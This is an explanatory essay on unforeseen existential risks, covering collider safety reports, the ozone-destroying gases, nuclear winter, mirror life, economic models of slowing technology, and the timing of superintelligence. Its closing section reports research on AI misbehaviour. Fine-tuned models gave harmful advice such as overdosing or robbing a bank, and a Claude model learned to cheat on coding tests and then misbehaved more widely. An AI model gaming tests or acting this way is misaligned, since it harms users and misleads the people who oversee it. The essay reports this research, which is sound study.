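The weak point of the formula is P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A bad argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If the chance of a far-fetched danger is one in a billion whether or not the argument holds, the total is also one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept this for dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world. They add that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Sceptics use the same symmetry argument against unforeseen dangers in general.

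The result therefore depends on how plausible the danger was before anyone wrote a safety report. For an unforeseen danger, P(X|¬A) is as hard to estimate as the catch-all. The formula is still useful because it stops people from treating a tiny calculated risk as the whole risk.

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, a risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million. Their account of lithium-7 has since proved wrong, but the error doesn't affect their argument, because the prediction for Bravo was badly wrong whatever the cause.

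### Fears about particle colliders

In 1999 a public dispute began over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, suggests that a physicist started part of the dispute while trying to reassure people. In answering fears about black holes, he mentioned strangelets, the particles in Bostrom's example of a planet-destroying experiment. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea.

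Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at very high energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The comparison is not exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at great speed, while particles that meet head-on in a collider can leave slow-moving debris, which would be more likely to react with ordinary matter. One group of physicists therefore worked out what would happen to strangelets created in space, and used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to set an upper limit on the risk. They concluded that ten years of running the collider carried a risk below 2 in 100 million.

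Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated.

Kent found plainer faults. The group claimed that its figure made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, but a limit of 2 in a billion per year allows up to a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth over that time. A second group, whose report Brookhaven had commissioned, described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, its members removed the phrase and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed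 readers to that version.

Kent noted that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. The true risk might have been zero, and the second group thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster. But he objected that the limits were too high to be reassuring by themselves. With about six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and the second group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, means up to 60,000. He calculated that a standard as strict as the one governments apply to radiation would allow an annual risk of at most about 1 in 10¹⁵.

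Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out another gap in the safety reports, which had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can inspect the record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right about survival as evidence, the gap was less serious than it looked.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was better built. Its main worry was black holes, and it used three arguments in turn:

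- Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were harmful.
- If they were both stable and uncharged, those that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

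A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They are not fully independent, since a deep mistake in physics could undermine more than one, but relying on several partly separate arguments is still much safer than relying on a single long one.

Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write that analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the chance that the calculation is wrong is so much larger. Ord and colleagues thought that the safety report was not enough to settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the report were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be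 below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for putting it that low. Their standard seems too demanding, since most physicists had independent reasons to find the disasters implausible. Both colliders later ran for years without harm, which rules out a large risk but is little evidence against a tiny one.

Scientists may also hesitate to discuss such dangers openly. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* reports a survey in which 20 of the 105 researchers approached replied. Some refused because they feared that journalists would use the results to suggest that present experiments were dangerous, although the organisers stressed that their findings had no bearing on existing or planned machines. The organisers suspected that some respondents had unconsciously given low figures for the same reason. Kent proposed agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes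 an experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. This would help only once someone had raised a suspicion of danger.

### Dangers found after decades of use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, went on sale in the 1930s. They passed the usual safety tests because they hardly react with anything, but that also allows them to last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from that light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974.

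They found the danger by asking where the gases went after leaking out. Anyone could have asked that in 1930, but chemists then knew much less about the stratosphere and could not have measured tiny traces of the gases in the air. They probably could not have found the danger when the gases first went on sale, but probably could have found it some years before anyone did.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss that the earlier warning and forecasts had not included. Two years later governments agreed to limit the gases responsible. Read's example of bromine suggests that they had that much time partly because manufacturers happened to choose chlorine rather than bromine.

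The danger of nuclear winter took almost as long to recognise. In 1982 and 1983, scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Much of the evidence was available far earlier, since cities had burned in the Second World War and people knew that smoke blocks light. Military planners had studied blast and radiation closely but paid little attention to where the smoke would go. Researchers still disagree about how severe the cooling would be, because it depends on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

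Many people had feared since 1945 that nuclear war could end humanity, although nobody had yet found a plausible mechanism. In an interview quoted in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord says he thinks their fear was reasonable, because a weapon that released so much more energy than any before it was likely to have some effect that nobody had worked out. This supports judging a technology by its general features when nobody can name a specific danger. But the same reasoning would have counted against the colliders, which also went beyond anything people had done before.

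### A warning before the technology exists

Scientists warned about the dangers of mirror life before anyone had made a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural enemies. They thought that nobody should make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that the bacteria would be safe. They believed that making a mirror organism would take at least another decade.

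The warning about mirror cells came early enough for people to act on it easily. Although no mirror cell exists, researchers could foresee the danger because it follows from well-understood biology. But the warning could have come sooner. Chemists had known about mirror-image molecules since the nineteenth century, and researchers had been working towards mirror cells for years before a large group examined what might happen if one escaped.

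Nobody can confirm the warning without taking the risk it describes. If researchers heed it, people may never learn whether the danger was real. Jonas's defence of alarmists faced the same difficulty.

### What the scientists of 1930 could have known

Ord's imagined panel of scientists in 1930 would have missed AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In notes quoted in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, he points out that nobody had yet invented the computer and that scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s.

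The result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. H. G. Wells described a war fought with atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and Ćirković points out that the novel helped to inspire Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, artificial workers wipe out humanity. A panel with a few writers on it might have listed both nuclear weapons and something like AI.

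But the panel would have had no good way to tell those dangers from the rest. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars. In 1930 the leading physicists would have taken atomic bombs little more seriously than a Martian invasion, and Rutherford was still dismissing atomic power in 1933. A government that prepared for everything in Wells's novels would have wasted most of its money. The panel would have failed because it lacked the evidence to rank the possibilities, rather than because it hadn't thought of them.

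The fears that scientists investigated most thoroughly in advance, about igniting the atmosphere and creating particles that would consume the planet, were apparently groundless. The harm from fallout and CFCs came from effects that experts had neglected or not yet discovered. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and it leaves out dangers that people foresaw and avoided. Mirror life may turn out to be one of them. Still, these cases give little reason to think that the dangers people examine most carefully are the most likely to harm them.

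In other cases, somebody gave a correct warning and the people in charge did not act on it. Price discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned that cold weather might make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but NASA launched anyway. The engineers had too few trials to calculate a probability. Price argues that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement like theirs, because waiting for better numbers is also a choice.

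Such cases can make accidents look easier to foresee than they were. After an accident, investigators look for a memo that predicted it and often find one. They rarely count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. To judge how seriously to take a warning, an official would need to know how often similar warnings turn out to be right, which lists of ignored warnings don't show. The *Challenger* warning deserved a hearing because it came from engineers who knew the part and could explain how it might fail.

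### Mapping technologies before anyone builds them

Ćirković thinks that people could foresee dangers much better than they have. He objects that Bostrom's urn treats invention as luck, when each new technology grows out of existing ones through steps that engineers can explain. He proposes drawing a "tech tree", a chart like those in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before reaching the next. Researchers would then mark the dangerous branches, and governments could steer away from them before anyone reached them.

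Ćirković compares this to repairing a car. The owner may despair of finding a fault among thousands of parts, but a good mechanic needs only a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković also draws on "exploratory engineering", which works out what known physics would allow people to build, even if they can't build it yet. The warning about mirror life is a good example of what this approach can achieve, although the scientists who issued it were not following his plan.

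For the practical work, he suggests methods that score technologies on many conflicting criteria and combine the scores, while allowing for vague or uncertain inputs. These could help a government decide which known research programmes to examine first, but they only cover technologies that someone has already listed.

Ćirković considers the objection that mapping such dangers in advance is too complex. According to this objection, a technology that nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge, and the worst threats may come from subtle social effects that are even harder to model. He replies that experts have often called things impossible that later became routine. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the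 burden is on sceptics to prove that such a map is impossible.

These examples count against him as well. Comte and Wright both tried to predict the limits of future technology and got them wrong. A tech tree drawn by the best physicists of early 1933 would probably have shown atomic energy as a dead end. The mechanic learned from existing cars that have broken down many times, while the tech tree would have to cover machines that nobody has built. Popper's argument sets a firmer limit, since a technology that depends on an undiscovered principle can't be put on the tree until somebody discovers that principle.

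Publishing a good map would also be dangerous, because explaining a danger can spread it. Szilard faces this problem in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, and a map of the most destructive branches would present it on a larger scale. Keeping the map secret would reduce that risk, but fewer people could then check it for mistakes.

Within those limits, such a map is worth pursuing. Some dangers lie only a few steps beyond present knowledge, and the delays in recognising the dangers of CFCs and nuclear winter suggest that scientists could have found them earlier if more people had been paid to look. Even a partial map would need constant revision, because each discovery can open new branches. Ćirković also concedes that a map showing where it is fairly safe to go cannot guarantee that people will go there.

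## Whether slowing technology lowers the total danger

A government can guard against dangers that nobody has foreseen only by changing how fast new technology, or some broad class of it, comes into use. Delay gives researchers time to find hazards and develop safeguards, but it also leaves people living for longer with existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons, and postpones inventions that might protect them. Economists have built several models of this choice, and the results differ mainly because the economists make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how people learn about it.

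### Risk per year and risk per invention

Some risk, which researchers call state risk, builds up with each year that passes. As long as countries keep nuclear arsenals, for example, every year brings some chance of war, even if nobody invents anything. Transition risk comes with each invention, from making it or first using it, as with the first atomic test. It does not depend on how long people waited beforehand.

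Suppose ten inventions lie ahead, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Existing dangers add a further 0.1 per cent chance each year until the tenth invention removes them. People can make one invention a year or slow to one every ten years.

| | Risk from the inventions | Risk from existing dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10 years) | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Slow (100 years), nothing learned | 9.6% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
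| Slow, each invention made 10 times safer | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Slow, and existing dangers also made 20 times smaller | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If inventions that would have appeared over ten years are spread over a hundred, the delay alone does not make them safer, and it exposes people to all other dangers for another ninety years. If researchers use the time to make each invention ten times safer, the total danger is almost the same as at full speed. Slowing down reduces both the risk from inventions and the risk from existing dangers only if the existing dangers also become more than ten times smaller per year, because people live with them for ten times as long.

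In the example, moving faster is safer because the tenth invention is assumed to bring safety. If no invention ever brought safety, the existing dangers would continue at any speed, so slowing down would not prolong them.

### Russian roulette with ideas

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones described a "Russian roulette" model in which all the risk comes from new ideas, each with a small chance of killing everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speed does not change the total risk in such a model. Developing the same ideas sooner only brings the risk forward, and people can lower the total only by giving up some ideas.

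People may want to slow technology once they are rich. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more. In Jones's model, if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the best policy is to stop advancing technology at some level.

Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. A planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the simplest case, where growth stops when the AI does, the planner should stop once

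value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. Suppose that growth is 10 per cent and the risk 1 per cent, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, the ratio takes 50 years to reach ten, and the planner accepts a 39 per cent chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off one step faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), the ratio takes six years and the risk is about 6 per cent.

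The answer depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model where extinction risk rises gradually to a limit. When the curvature of the utility function is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Jones's approach covers unforeseen dangers because it assigns a chance of death to each new idea without specifying the cause. But that chance can't be estimated from the historical record. The model also leaves out learning, so the risk from the next idea stays the same even after a thousand harmless ones.

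### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner started from risk per year. They let the yearly danger depend on how advanced technology is, so that the total is the danger at each level multiplied by the time people spend there:

total = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the danger at that level and *Ȧ* is the speed of advance. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and therefore halves the total danger. Catastrophe is certain at any speed unless the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it does, advancing faster gets people through the dangerous levels sooner. Standing still is the worst choice because the danger at the current level then continues for ever.

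They also argued that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, so the yearly danger may rise and then decline, as some pollution does when countries develop. In their simulation, the yearly danger is about 0.1 per cent now and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

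That gain is modest, so waiting would do only modest harm. A ten-year standstill with a yearly danger of 0.1 per cent would lower the chance of survival by a little under 0.7 percentage points. If people used the pause to learn how to avoid even a 2 per cent risk, the chance of survival would rise by far more than the wait had lowered it.

The result also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology accelerates, and the acceleration makes catastrophe certain where people might otherwise have survived. Treaties and careful long-term studies may well follow such a timetable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites Wei Dai's similar argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort,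 so slower growth gives its builders more time.

They found that the effect of speed on the risk per invention depends on what happens when people try several new things at once. In their model, the yearly danger rises with the speed of invention raised to a power *ζ*. If safety policy doesn't change, doubling the speed multiplies the risk per invention by 2^(*ζ*−1). Speed therefore has no effect on this risk when *ζ* = 1, as in Jones's models, but doubling the speed doubles the risk when *ζ* = 2, perhaps because regulators can't watch so many experiments or because their side effects combine. *Existential Risk and Growth*, the December 2025 revision of their paper, adds that the safest speed may then be limited, but stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). Its abstract says that the safest speed "may easily be high".

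The yearly danger in this model can include unforeseen causes. The safety spending is harder to extend to them, because in the model the planner knows how much danger each sacrifice removes, which is hard to know for a cause nobody has thought of. A richer world could pay for more refuges and emergency food, but wealth alone does not reveal which products are dangerous. For unforeseen dangers, the case for speed therefore rests mostly on shorter exposure, which helps only if later technology is safer.

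### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be disastrous. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. Because society learns about the danger as time passes, the best course in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, once a disaster looks unlikely.

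Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the danger will be discovered. After five years without such a discovery, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 3.5 per cent, and after ten to 1.2 per cent. An industry that waits avoids being locked in to the technology during the years when it is most likely to be dangerous.

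Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that if a technology's possible damage grows in proportion to its productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong.

The economist Gans (2024) showed that the best speed of adoption depends heavily on how people learn about a technology's harms. If harms become visible only through use, delaying a technology also delays the evidence, and faster adoption may be better, especially when people can reverse it. Slower adoption can still be better for other technologies. People can discover a website's faults by using it, with little harm, but they may discover the dangers of a self-spreading organism only when it is too late.

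These models depend on somebody recognising the harm when it appears. The refrigerant gases were used for four decades before anyone did, and by this reasoning each of those years would have counted as evidence that they were safe. The models are better suited to dangers of unknown size and timing than to dangers that nobody knows how to look for.

### What faster science brings and costs

The most detailed figures come from Clancy's study of biology, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody earning $50,000 a year. He then asked whether faster science would still be worthwhile if it brought forward a "time of perils", in which people could engineer viruses deadlier than natural ones.

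If extinction is impossible, science is fairly clearly worthwhile. That would change only if the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or some 12 million in a world of eight billion. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply far fewer deaths than that.

When extinction is included, the answer depends heavily on whose forecasts are used. Clancy calculates that the experts' figures imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' figures do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. That threshold is far higher with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although the two groups have since proved about equally accurate on short-term questions.

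He left out AI, partly because companies drive its progress more than the academic institutions he was studying do. He took the benefits of science from history, which includes every unplanned discovery, but the only new danger he added was one that people had already described. His estimate therefore counts unforeseen benefits but not unforeseen catastrophes, so it is too favourable to speeding up science if such catastrophes are likely.

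Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs". If that is true, attempts to slow only the harmful techniques will often fail. But von Neumann thought people might keep the two kinds apart for about five years, and Clancy notes that a few years could matter a great deal if much more powerful AI is coming soon.

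### How often caution has been a mistake

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to act against dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, many from books attacking regulation, and judged that only four were genuine. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner later described the results for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

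About a third of the 88 cases were real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that never led to regulation, such as the claim that a measles vaccine causes autism, and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

Real dangers outnumbered confirmed false alarms by about seven to one, even though many of the cases came from people looking for false alarms. This is good evidence against the claim that precautions are usually taken against dangers that aren't real. It is weaker evidence that the rules were worth their cost, since a real but tiny risk can still lead to an expensive rule. All 88 cases also began with suspicion of a particular danger. A ban based on unforeseen danger has no particular suspicion to test, so nobody could ever gather the evidence needed to declare it a false alarm.

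Two of the four show how caution can do harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed an increase in cases of a rare nerve disease among them. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The feared epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. This would have kept the protection and avoided most of the harm, but officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

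The other case is food irradiation, which kills germs in meat and spices. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and gave few further approvals until the 1980s. Reviews from 1981 onwards found irradiated food safe to eat. Irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, by one estimate. Hansen and Tickner thought consumers lost little, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

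Critics often cite nuclear power as a more harmful example of slowing technology, since the United States burned coal and gas that reactors might have replaced. Hansen and Tickner dispute this example because American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors, largely for financial reasons, by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Fear did not start the decline, though it may have added to it. The slowdown in medical implants is easier to measure. Gans cites a finding that implant patents fell by 35 per cent after a threatened extension of legal liability, and some of the lost devices would presumably have helped patients.

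The best-known voluntary pause began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and other American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered gut bacteria might escape and spread drug resistance or cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. American funding rules followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the feared harms failed to appear.

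This pause did little harm to research because it lasted about seven months and was meant to settle a definite question. It may not have prevented any disaster. Its most useful result for guarding against unforeseen dangers was the idea of working with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Using such bacteria limits the harm from any genes they carry, including harm nobody has imagined, and it let research continue. A few hundred scientists using mostly public money could agree on such rules far more easily than rival companies or countries.

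### When to build superintelligence

Arguments about when to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) weigh the risk of launching it against the risk of waiting. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), safety research gradually reduces the one-off risk of launching, while waiting exposes humanity to other dangers that a successful AI would end. The best time to launch in this model is when another year of research would remove no more risk than the year of waiting adds.

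Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year. The first year of waiting cuts the launch risk by one percentage point and adds 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 22 years, until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

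Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied similar mathematics to the interests of people alive today. He compared AI development to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

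He did not recommend accepting such odds, and his later models include the option of waiting while safety improves. In the simplest of these, a launch risk of 10 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies no delay, because about 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years, and the risk at launch is still about 19 per cent.

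The same launch risk therefore justifies a 22-year wait in one calculation and no wait in the other. The calculations differ over whether ordinary deaths count against delay, and whether people not yet born count at all. Introducing a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced that risk. Häggström is 58, and AI is his main worry about living to 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he called accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

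Bostrom's more useful suggestion, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. Researchers can learn more from the real system than from guesses about it. This suits dangers that nobody could foresee from weaker models, as long as the system is safe to test. Bostrom also listed ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, the eventual jump could be more abrupt.

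Even developers who want to slow down may not manage it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause or slower progress if their rivals did the same. They modelled two firms that raise the risk of disaster by advancing AI, where the risk ends once both stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop eventually. If each finds out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains much by stopping first. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The firms in this model know how the risk grows, whereas rivals facing an unforeseen danger might see no reason to stop.

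In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects that gradual progress would make the threat visible in existing systems, so the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. They would have much less time to see the threat if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

### Evidence that could separate the two sides

Introducing technologies more slowly should reduce the number of serious surprises per new product if the delay teaches people about hazards. If delay only postpones the surprises, the number per product should stay the same. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that introduced similar chemicals, drugs or organisms at different speeds, and counting the harms that nobody had predicted at the time of approval.

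Any study of whether slowing technology lowers the total danger would have to allow for countries that learned from others. The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide because a regulator, Frances Kelsey, held up its approval from 1960 until European doctors discovered the harm. Her delay protected Americans partly because other countries were already using the drug. If the whole world had waited, only better testing could have revealed the danger. The most informative cases are therefore those in which every country waited, and there are very few of them.

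The case for speed also implies that the yearly danger from existing technology should start to fall as societies grow richer and more advanced. Clancy cites evidence that rich countries have devoted a growing share of research to health, which fits the idea that societies use wealth to become safer. A sustained fall in nuclear close calls or laboratory escapes would be more direct evidence, while a continued rise would suggest that growth is not yet making people safer.

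An AI developer could hold back a finished model for several months and count the serious faults its testers found that the usual checks had missed. A longer delay would probably be worthwhile if they kept finding new ones. If they stopped, the developer would have less reason to wait, although the testers might only have run out of faults they knew how to look for.

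## Whether AI makes unforeseen dangers more likely

AI could make unforeseen dangers more likely by behaving in ways its developers did not expect, or by speeding up research so that people have less time to study each invention. A sufficiently capable AI might also overpower humanity in a way nobody has thought of. The evidence is strongest for unexpected behaviour and weakest for an AI overpowering humanity. But AI may also help people find dangers sooner.

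### Models that surprise their makers

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found one of the best-documented surprises in AI behaviour while testing whether language models could describe their own habits. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (given it a little extra training on a narrow task) to write insecure code. When they asked the new model to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend, it gave itself a low score. Betley then asked it questions unrelated to code. The model chose leading Nazis as dinner guests and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that no theory had led them to look for this.

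In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that included a security flaw and no warning. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. However, the eight questions tended to bring out the behaviour. On a larger set that the team had fixed in advance, the rate for the retrained GPT-4o was 6 per cent, according to AXRP.

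Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They and other researchers varied the training data to find out what causes it:

| Extra training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% (GPT-4o) |
| Secure code for the same requests | 2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for | Few |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some, mostly when the question resembled the training data |
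| Bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports | Up to 40% |

Training on the same flawed code did little damage when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as their content. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) supports this. It describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on wrong answers strengthened the pattern, and one model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Strengthening the pattern directly also made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the bad behaviour.

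Before publishing, Betley's team described the experiment to other researchers and asked them to predict the result. Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that these researchers did not expect it. He called this "a little survey" and gave no figures, so it is only modest evidence, but it is better than people's recollections, because a surprising result often seems obvious afterwards.

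Insecure code is an artificial example, since no developer would choose to train a product on it. Evans considers a later experiment at Anthropic more worrying. Researchers there trained a Claude model on coding tasks much as the company normally does, but some of the tasks could be passed by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. Developers could set such tasks by mistake and get the same result.

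*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect less stable than the first results implied. Narrow training could produce misalignment, but its strength depended on minor features of the data. The misaligned models at first seemed to recover after very few good examples, but most of this recovery came from differences in the length of the answers. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the misalignment in GPT-4o. That result may be sound, but these findings are a reason to check it with answers of equal length.

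The reported rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, which model judges the answers and where they set the cut-off. To make results comparable, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the misalignment is not just a side effect of extra training. But two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

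### Predicting misbehaviour before training

Once researchers knew that emergent misalignment existed, they could try to predict it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the test questions, before any narrow training, and used this to predict how well aligned its answers would be after that training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder test. A forecaster sees a model, a set of training data and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, and must predict whether the training will make that failure significantly more common. Leading AI models did no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 per cent and Fable 5 scored 51.0 per cent.

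Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into two steps. First, an AI system read the training data and rated how strongly they pushed towards each type of failure. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how common each failure usually was and how prone the model being trained already was to it. This method scored 69.7 per cent on models stronger than any it had learned from. The most useful signal was the dataset's highest rating for any type of failure, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of types that later appeared.

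This is encouraging, because a developer might be able to tell that some data are generally risky without knowing what will go wrong. But Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test for 16 types of failure they had listed beforehand, so their method cannot detect other types. Nobody had listed emergent misalignment as a possible failure before Betley and colleagues came across it.

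Forecasts of AI's abilities have a similar limitation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that scores on established tests often improve predictably with more computing power, while new kinds of ability tend to appear in surprising ways. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A forecaster could have predicted that growth without foreseeing that models would go from near-random guessing on difficult science questions in early 2023 to outscoring PhD-level experts two years later.

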